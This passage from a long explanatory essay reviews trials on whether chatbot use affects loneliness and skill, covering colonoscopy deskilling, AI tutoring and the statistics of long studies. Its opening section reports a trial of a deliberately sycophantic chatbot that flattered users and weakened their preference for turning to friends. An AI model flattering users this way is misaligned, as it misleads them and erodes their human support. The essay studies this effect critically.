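The neutral chatbot may have raised satisfaction, or the sycophantic one may have lowered it, so the difference doesn't show that flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI. The group with no chatbot provides little evidence about what happened during the trial, since its members answered surveys only at the start and end. The neutral chatbot was also an unusual product, because a second program rewrote its replies to remove any remaining approval.

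Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues had named four main outcomes in advance. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of them: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how highly they rated themselves. On the fourth, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

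That shift appeared early and then persisted, so it doesn't look like a harm that builds up over weeks. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot also expected to need more effort (0.18 SD) to make a friend or relative understand them. Each conversation may have a brief effect that the next one renews, in which case the harm might end when people stop talking to the chatbot. Or people's expectations may change quickly and stay changed. Researchers could find out by testing people again some weeks after their last conversation.

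People's ratings of how well the chatbot understood them did rise over the three weeks, and they rose faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The chatbots started afresh each time, so memory of earlier conversations can't explain the rise. Users are also unlikely to avoid flattery on their own. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

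### The trial behind the loneliness headlines

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The trial was one of two studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab covered in a March 2025 Fortune article, which opened by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier (Fortune, 2025).

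None of those assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to the October 2025 revision of the paper. The headlines came from a different analysis. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day but could go on for longer, and those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent. Fortune did quote the researchers' word "correlated" further down. The trial's randomisation doesn't make that correlation stronger evidence of cause, because participants chose how much more to use ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month may well talk to it more, and a year-long survey described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) suggests that loneliness does lead people to chatbots. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would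 have to assign the amount, for example five minutes a day to some people and forty to others.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also couldn't show whether using it at all made people lonelier. The versions might all have been harmless or all equally harmful.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or, as a control, playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

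Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships, though the measure counted both help and harm. The study did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, and people with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see it as humanlike.

Before and after the four weeks, participants in the 981-person trial also said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or with an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations led to a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise, and impersonal ones to hardly any change. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the difference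 between the groups.

Shi and colleagues see this as a pattern that is hard to break, because a good experience with AI makes people more likely to return to it, and human support then comes to seem like more trouble. The trial is consistent with that account, but it recorded preferences only at the start and the end, so it can't show whether they were still changing. After a month of talking to ChatGPT about their problems, participants might simply have learned that it is better at this than they expected. Their stated preferences may also differ from what they do. Using such a preference as a surrogate, an early measurement that replaces a later outcome such as isolation, would require separate evidence.

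### Taking the assistant away

New users are getting harder to find, and a trial that starts with them can only study as much exposure as fits within its duration. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks. It randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The comparison group gave up AI for a day, rather than not at all, partly to reduce dropout and partly to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

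Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and reported more social support (0.10 SD). They did not work noticeably more or less, and their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Some comments from the 14-day group suggest an explanation. About 8% said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe from a relative. If that is typical, an assistant could make people lonelier without acting as a companion, by answering questions they used to ask each other. But 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, which they might also have gained by giving up a game or a streaming service. The trial had no group that gave up something else for two weeks, so it can't separate the effects of giving up AI from those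 of a break in routine.

Zhao and colleagues surveyed participants again two weeks after the trial, and 442 replied. Those from the 14-day group were still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD. The larger figure is not good evidence that the benefit grew, because it comes from fewer people and a different statistical model. It is also unclear why the benefit lasted. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage did not differ significantly among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records.

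The trial's main weakness is attrition. By the end of the trial, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had left, and at the follow-up 24% and 34% were missing. If people with busy social lives were the most likely to leave the one-day group, those who remained would have been lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would have looked more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for the uneven losses and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

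Other problems could have biased the result in either direction. Only 81% of the people in the 14-day group who finished the trial fully complied, which probably made the effect look smaller. People in that group also knew they had given up AI, earned an $80 bonus for it, and may have wanted to report that the effort had been worthwhile. All the participants had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, an offer that the people who depend on it most would probably have refused.

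Taking AI away from existing users can still reveal effects that a short trial on new users would almost certainly miss. Suppose two years of daily use have made someone 0.3 SD lonelier because she has stopped asking friends and colleagues for help. If new users changed at the same steady rate, a two-week trial would have to detect an effect of about 0.006 SD. But if a third of the harm disappears within two weeks of stopping, a deactivation experiment has to detect 0.1 SD, which is about the size of the effect Zhao and colleagues found. The experiment would miss the other 0.2 SD because people in both groups would still have it.

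A deactivation experiment therefore measures the effect of stopping, which may be much smaller than the effect of the earlier use. If friends had drifted away and did not come back within two weeks, the experiment would not detect that loss, however large it was. Park Grass had a similar problem, since withholding the ammonium sulphate did not remove the acid already in the soil.

Zhao and colleagues did find a possible sign that past use matters. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early users may have different jobs or personalities, or more friends to turn to when they stop using the assistant. The researchers balanced account age between the 14-day and one-day groups, which makes the comparison between those groups fair among both longtime and newer users, but doesn't remove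 other differences between these two kinds of user.

Another result in the same analysis counts against an effect of cumulative exposure. The number of minutes people spent with AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping. If total use mattered, someone who used ChatGPT for two hours a day should have benefited more than someone who used it for 15 minutes. People may have estimated their minutes badly, or how long they have had the habit may matter more than how much they use AI each day, but the finding on account age is too weak to be strong evidence on its own.

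### From a few hours to several years

The trials that assigned people to use AI involved surprisingly little of it.

| Trial | Assigned use | Total per person | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations of 5–10 minutes | 1.7–3.3 hours | Warmer or colder versions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations of 7–20 turns | Varied | Other chatbots, or none |
| Fang and colleagues | About 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 2.3 hours, or more by choice | Other topics; text or voice |
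| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | At least 3.5 hours | Word games |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations of 15–20 minutes | 1.3–1.7 hours | A chatbot without personal information |

Someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, the minimum in the deactivation experiment, spends 3.5 hours on it in two weeks and about 91 hours in a year.

A null result after a few weeks of use can rule out a large, fast effect but not a slow one. For example, a harm growing by 0.02 SD a month would, after four weeks, fall well within the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health.

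Four weeks can be enough to find a benefit, at least in people who are unwell. Psychiatric News (2025) describes promising results from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained by its developers on simulated therapy sessions. The 210 participants had marked symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and 106 of them received the chatbot and daily prompts to use it for four weeks. Because the participants had more room to improve than the general public and the chatbot was built for treatment, the trial provides little evidence about everyday assistants. But it does show that the lack of benefits in other trials is not simply because four weeks is too short for anyone to feel better.

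Whether a chatbot benefits people depends on what it replaces. In a preregistered study by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues, summarised in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, messaging a stranger daily did more for loneliness than messaging a supportive chatbot daily. A chatbot that is no worse than word games could still leave people worse off if it replaced contact with other people.

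Extending a trend from weeks to years is also unsafe. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week, from somewhere near the middle of a 100-point scale. At that rate, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven months, which is implausible. The rise must slow at some point, but four weekly measurements can't show when.

The studies that cover a year are not randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing and less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for the missing 63% with a statistical model of who returns, but they could not check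 how the people who dropped out were doing. Some may have lost interest after making new friends, and others may have been too unwell to reply.

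## Does regular use of AI erode skill?

Skill is easier to test than loneliness because an examiner can set tasks with known answers instead of relying on questionnaires. But testing people with the AI switched on can hide most of a loss in skill. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of the growths in a set of scans, a detection program finds 90%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 20% × 10% = 2%. If the doctor's own rate drops to 60%, they miss 40% × 10% = 4%, so a 20-point drop in the unassisted rate lowers the assisted rate by only two points. For an 80% chance of detecting the unassisted drop, an auditor would need about 80 growths before and 80 after. Detecting the assisted drop would take more than 1,100 each time.

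The AI compensates for any skill the doctor has lost, but the doctor's own skill matters again when the AI breaks down or misses something. To find out how much skill is left, evaluators have to test the doctor without the AI.

### A fall in Poland

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around any possible polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

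*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some from the three months before AI software arrived in late 2021 and the rest from the three months after. Once installed, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the 19 doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% on the days without it afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had 28 years of experience.

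The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). But they are so rare that the true figure could have fallen or risen by about half.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the doctors' skill stayed the same and the additional patients caused the whole fall, the doctors would have found adenomas in only about 14% of those patients, half the earlier rate. That is roughly the rate among the study's patients under 60, but the median age dropped only from 62 to 59. So the waiting list probably doesn't explain all of a six-point fall. But if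 the true fall was 1.6 points, the smallest in the interval, a rate of about 25% among the additional patients would explain all of it.

Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, which barely changed the result. They couldn't adjust properly for why each patient was examined, because the reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on the days they used it. That was higher than the rate on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% they found before they had any software. Either a change in patients or a loss of skill could have lowered both later rates, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

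The study does show how much the choice of comparison matters. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than detection without it in the same three months, but 3.1 points lower than detection before AI was introduced, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unassisted group had already become worse through using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used AI before.

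The drop could also be seasonal, since the study compared autumn with winter and had no data from an earlier winter. Zhou points out that it's unclear whether everyone examined without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to an AI-free day. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so it can't show whether they had simply begun to hurry. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four.

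Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a surprisingly short time for someone with 28 years of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign explanation, in which doctors get less practice at searching because the software does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. A doctor who has only stopped paying attention may recover in days, without the retraining that a lost skill requires.

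### No fall in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is quicker to collect than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's own estimate of polyp size.

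Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The trial would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a lasting six-point fall if results varied no more between doctors than chance would explain. When differences between the doctors are taken into account, the result is compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a rise of about two points. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between these doctors, the rise from the first phase to the last almost disappeared.

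That second result is less reassuring than it looks, because ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The less experienced doctors took about two years to reach the last phase and would normally have improved in that time, and the trial had no group of similar doctors who never used the software. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A hospital in Japan installed adenoma-detection software in half its examination rooms, and for three years its doctors examined patients in both kinds of room. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. An earlier summary of the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025),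 gives detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it. To look for a loss of skill, the researchers compared the doctors' results in unassisted procedures with an acceptable rate, keeping a running score for each block of 50 procedures. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over the three years, and the others showed no significant change.

Again, the study had no group of doctors working without AI, so better training or equipment might have offset a loss of skill. It also left out novices. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also mistakenly describes the fall in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

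| Study | Unassisted procedures compared | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived; then on AI-free days in the first months of use | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before AI; then after its removal | 28.3% and 27.2% (experienced); 31.9% and 36.3% (less experienced) |
| Okumura and colleagues | AI-free rooms during three years of use | No decline |

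All three studies therefore tested doctors without AI, but at different points. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may be temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using the software. The Polish and Norwegian figures don't strictly conflict. The Polish results imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 11% to 47%, and the Norwegian results for experienced doctors range from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A true fall of 20% in the odds would fit both and bring a detection rate of 28% down to about 24%.

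The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because doctors in both countries were still using AI on other patients, so a temporary effect of current use should have appeared in Japan too. Perhaps three years of data obscured an early dip, or perhaps the Polish patients changed more than the records show. The evidence for a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors is weak, but a smaller loss of attention remains plausible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are. None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. A trial that did so, and then tested everyone unassisted, would be much better evidence than another before-and-after comparison.

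### People who are still learning

Relying on AI may also keep students from acquiring a skill in the first place, and their performance with the tool can hide this. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which everyone took unaided.

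Another group practised with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Their practice scores were 127% higher, but their exam scores were about the same as those of students who practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success, even though neither had improved exam scores and one had done harm.

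Two trials published in 2026 had better results. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, in a mode designed to guide students towards an answer. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with ordinary lessons. The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, gives a standard error of 0.029, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, and its entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 at the end, so few dropped out. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most.

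Google and the organisation Fab AI ran this trial of Google's own product. Still, the logs of students' questions provide a rare week-by-week record of reliance. Requests for a solution fell from 25% of questions in the first week to 10% in the last. That share should have risen if students had been growing more dependent on the chatbot for answers. However, Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages, so students may have learned that asking for one was pointless.

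*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools, measured on assessments where students couldn't get help from AI, typically supervised pen-and-paper exams. Such assessments measure unaided skill better than final grades, which often include coursework.

AI may help students when it makes them think and harm them when it does the thinking for them. Bastani and colleagues provide the most direct support for this, because they randomly assigned both kinds of chatbot within one trial. The trials in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities involved different students as well as different tools, so comparing their gains with the loss in Turkey can't show whether the students or the tools explain the different results.

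A structured exercise isn't enough on its own, either. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a practice program in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. The program aimed for three correct answers in a row. More students reached that goal, but this alone did not improve their results on a later test. Adding AI help gave more encouraging results, though the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material that students had practised.

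None of these trials shows what happens to people who learn with AI for years. Students' improvement in fractions over eight weeks could continue, or turn into a loss if they came to depend on the hints. Schools could find out fairly cheaply by keeping part of every exam free of AI and comparing the same students' results on that part from year to year.

### Testing people at work with the AI switched off

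Workplaces rarely have exams, so they would need to create an equivalent. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular periods with the software off. An insurance company with 50 claims assessors could do this as follows.

1. Before introducing the AI, the company tests all the assessors on old claims into which an examiner has inserted 20 mistakes each.
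2. Every three months, each assessor does one two-hour session without AI and another with it, on randomly chosen days.
3. The examiner prepares several sets of claims of similar difficulty and rotates them among the assessors, so that a harder set doesn't look like a loss of skill.
4. The company decides in advance what fall would trigger retraining, and keeps the earlier results of people who leave.

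Each round of unassisted tests would include 1,000 inserted mistakes. If the share that assessors missed rose from 10% to 15%, the company would have about a 90% chance of detecting the change, or somewhat less if a few assessors accounted for most of the increase. The tests would take 800 hours a year, just under 1% of the assessors' working time, plus the time to prepare the claims.

The company could learn little about any one assessor from the tests, because each would see only 80 inserted mistakes a year without AI. Using the results to rank assessors would also give them a reason to cheat or to practise just before a test. Unassisted tests are also practice, so they might preserve a skill that was fading in offices without them. The company could check for this by testing a randomly chosen fifth of the assessors only once a year and seeing whether they did worse than the rest. If scores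 fell, the company would know that its staff could no longer manage as well without AI, but not whether AI was responsible.

The insurer's test takes staff time, but nobody's claim depends on it. In a hospital, switching off a useful tool may harm the patient being examined. In a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Suppose a hospital does 8,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 800 of them, roughly the number it would need in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as Poland's. In about 64 patients, doctors would find no adenoma when they would have found one with AI. Most of these growths would be small, but about ten patients would have an advanced growth or a cancer.

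This must be weighed against the harm testing might prevent. If the software broke down for 2% of procedures, and doctors' unassisted detection had fallen by six percentage points, about ten patients a year would be affected. On those figures, testing would do more harm than the lost skill would during breakdowns. That could change if doctors with weakened skills also missed more of what the software overlooked, but the hospital would need good reason to believe this before withholding AI from 800 people a year.

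The harm from withholding AI may also be much smaller than the meta-analysis implies. Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in a three-month trial (40.1% with AI, 41.8% without) and stopped using the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,356 people that found significant gains only in one exploratory subgroup, mostly in very small adenomas. No randomised trial has shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy leads to fewer cancers, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026).

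The software might even distract doctors from dangerous growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these numbers are small and that unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause, since cancers averaging 2 cm across are hard to overlook with or without software. They accept that doctors also found significantly more high-grade adenomas, the next most serious growths, without AI (4.6% against 3.0%). The rate for all advanced growths together did not differ significantly (4.7% against 4.1%). When doctors are this unsure whether a tool helps, a hospital can more easily justify switching it off for some patients, provided it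 tells them.

A second look would avoid most of the problem. The doctor could examine a stretch of bowel without AI, record what she found, then switch the software on and examine the same stretch again. The only drawback for the patient would be a longer examination. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial typically took nine minutes to inspect the bowel, so 800 repeat inspections would add about 120 hours a year. But doctors who know that a second look is coming may search less carefully the first time. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI.

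Switching the AI off for live patients merely to test the staff would be especially hard to defend in mammography, where its benefit is well established. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two doctors. But unassisted skill is easier to measure in mammography, because a mammogram is a still image and hospitals already know which women in their archives turned out to have cancer. They could mix old images, with the AI marks removed, into a doctor's ordinary list without withholding anything from a current patient. Colonoscopy units could do something similar with recorded videos, although a video can't test how well a doctor steers the camera or cleans and unfolds the bowel wall to see behind it.

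## How long must a study run, and with how many people?

For a harm that grows steadily, a short formula links the length of a trial to the number of people it needs. The formula depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, where *d* is the effect in SDs:

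people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 15.7 reflects how far two averages can differ by chance. With *n* people in each group, the typical chance difference (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) SDs. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) for *n* gives the formula. *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the number up to 16 to make it easier to remember.

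Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.01 SD a month. A one-month trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect this. After twelve months the effect would be 0.12 SD, and the trial would need 1,090 people per group. A twenty-four-month trial would need 273. Doubling the length of a trial doubles the effect, so the trial needs a quarter as many people and half as many total months of participation. Going from twelve months to twenty-four reduces that total from about 13,000 months per group to 6,500.

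With 80% power, a study misses one real harm in five, which may be too many when safety is at stake. Raising the power to 95% changes the 16 in Lehr's rule to 26, so the study needs about 60% more people. Detecting rare harms takes far larger groups. If AI use doubled the yearly rate of a type of mental health crisis from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people, Lehr's rule for yes-or-no outcomes would require about 24,000 people per group at 80% power.

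Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by also testing them before the trial. If first and last scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it, but the correlation usually weakens over the years, which makes the reduction smaller.

Zhao and colleagues benefited from this in their deactivation experiment. They recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but the effect on loneliness was only 0.10 SD. With the 500 people who finished, a simple comparison of final scores would have had about a 20% chance of detecting an effect that small. Their analysis used the first survey and four later ones, which made the estimate about as precise as a simple comparison of three or four times as many people. Even so, the power was only about 60%, and statistically significant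 estimates from studies with such low power tend to be too large.

Assigning whole offices or schools to use AI, so that colleagues don't influence the comparison group, reduces precision because people in the same office resemble one another and each adds less information. The number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per office and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between offices. With 50 people per office and a ρ of 0.05, the twelve-month trial would need about 3,760 people per group instead of 1,090.

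### When people leave

If 3% of the remaining participants drop out each month, 69% are left after a year and 48% after two. That rate is optimistic for online volunteers. The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots lost 9% of its participants in four weeks, and the survey of Character.AI users lost 63% in about a year, or roughly 8% a month. The table shows how many people each group needs if the harm grows by 0.01 SD a month.

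| Length | Effect at the end | Needed at the end | Recruits if 3% leave each month | Recruits if 8% leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 161,800 | 170,600 |
| 6 months | 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 5,230 | 7,190 |
| 12 months | 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 1,570 | 2,960 |
| 24 months | 0.24 SD | 273 | 566 | 2,020 |
| 36 months | 0.36 SD | 121 | 363 | 2,440 |

If 8% of participants drop out each month, a two-year trial needs the fewest recruits. In a longer trial, the losses outweigh the growth in the effect. If 3% drop out each month, the trial that needs the fewest recruits lasts about five and a half years. In both cases 86% of participants have left by the end, and few readers would trust the result.

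Recruiting extra people can offset the number who drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group, and at the end 100 people in the comparison group and 160 in the chatbot group are severely lonely. If half of the severely lonely chatbot users have left and everyone else has stayed, the researchers will count 80 severely lonely people among the remaining 920, or 8.7%, against 10% in the comparison group, and the chatbot will seem to have reduced loneliness. A trial ten times as large with the same pattern of dropout would give the same wrong result with a narrower margin of error.

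Lee bounds show how much uneven dropout could have biased the result. Researchers discard people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share, first discarding those with the highest scores, then repeating the calculation with the lowest. In the example, they would discard 80 people from the comparison group. If all 80 were severely lonely, the rate of severe loneliness in that group would fall to 2.2%, and if none were, it would rise to 10.9%. The chatbot's effect could therefore range from a decrease in severe loneliness of 2.2 percentage points to an increase of 6.5.

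*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports uneven dropout in two of its four experiments, but no more than about 5% of participants left any of the four, and AI's advantage held across the whole range between the bounds on the effect. Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of one group and 26% of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that wide widens the bounds by about 0.25 SD in each direction, so they would easily include zero.

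Lee bounds also apply only to people who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were assigned to. To learn about the others, researchers have to find them, for instance by paying for a final survey even if a participant stopped using the chatbot months ago.

### When more people don't help

These calculations all assume that the harm is visible from the start. If a reserve hides the harm, as chalk did at Broadbalk, *d* is zero until the reserve runs out, and a study that ends before then will miss the harm no matter how many people it includes.

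Suppose AI use slowly drains some mental reserve, that the time it takes to run out is spread evenly across users between two and ten years, and that each user suffers a harm of 0.8 SD once their reserve is gone.

- **After 18 months** nobody has been harmed, and a trial with a million people would find nothing.
- **After three years** an eighth of users have been harmed. The average effect is 0.1 SD, and the trial needs 1,570 people per group.
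- **After four years** a quarter have been harmed. The average effect is 0.2 SD, and 393 people per group are enough.

The result after 18 months would look the same whether the harm was still to come or would never come. If researchers can measure the reserve itself, as the repair company could, the formula works again.

### Monitoring without a comparison group

Often the only evidence is a series of monthly figures for a whole school system or profession. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of such data it takes to detect a steady trend. They studied ozone and ultraviolet radiation, but the formula applies to any similar series:

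*n*\* = [(3.3 × σ ÷ |ω|) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- ***n*\*** is the number of years needed for a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the 5% level.
- **σ** is the SD of the monthly noise, meaning the ups and downs that remain after removing the trend and the seasons.
- **ω** is the trend, in the same units per year. The bars mean that its direction doesn't matter.
- **φ** is the autocorrelation, or how strongly one month's noise resembles the previous month's. Zero means not at all, and values near 1 mean very strongly.
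- **3.3** is the 2 standard errors that count as detection, plus 1.3 for the 90% chance of reaching them.

Suppose students take a monthly test without AI. The average score has monthly noise of 5 points, an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a true decline of 1 point a year. Detecting the decline would take (3.3 × 5 ÷ 1 × √3)^(2/3) ≈ 9.3 years, by which time the average would have fallen by more than 9 points. If the decline were twice as fast, detection would still take nearly six years.

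Without autocorrelation, the study would need to run for 6.5 years. But when one bad month tends to follow another, chance alone produces long declines that look like a trend, so an analyst who ignores autocorrelation will underestimate the required length by almost three years.

The estimated waiting time is uncertain because the analyst has to estimate the autocorrelation from early data. Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. If the autocorrelation of 0.5 came from two years of monthly scores, the 95% interval for the waiting time would run from about 6 to 15 years.

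If the test changes halfway through and the new version is harder or easier by an unknown amount, the analyst must estimate that difference in difficulty as well as the trend. This also lengthens the wait by more than half, to between 14 and 15 years. Ignoring the difference is worse, since it can create a false trend or hide a real one. Giving both versions side by side for a while avoids much of the delay.

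Choosing carefully what to measure, and where, can shorten a study by decades. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a change of 5% per decade in surface ozone would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 years in Samoa, where the readings are much noisier. Anyone planning to monitor AI's effects could compare old records from several schools or hospitals and start with those whose records fluctuate least.

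The formula assumes that the influence of one month's noise fades quickly, but some records drift for years without any lasting cause. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, warn that the significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the noise. A test series only a few years old is too short to check those assumptions well, so nine years is probably closer to a minimum than a forecast.

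### Looking at the results before the end

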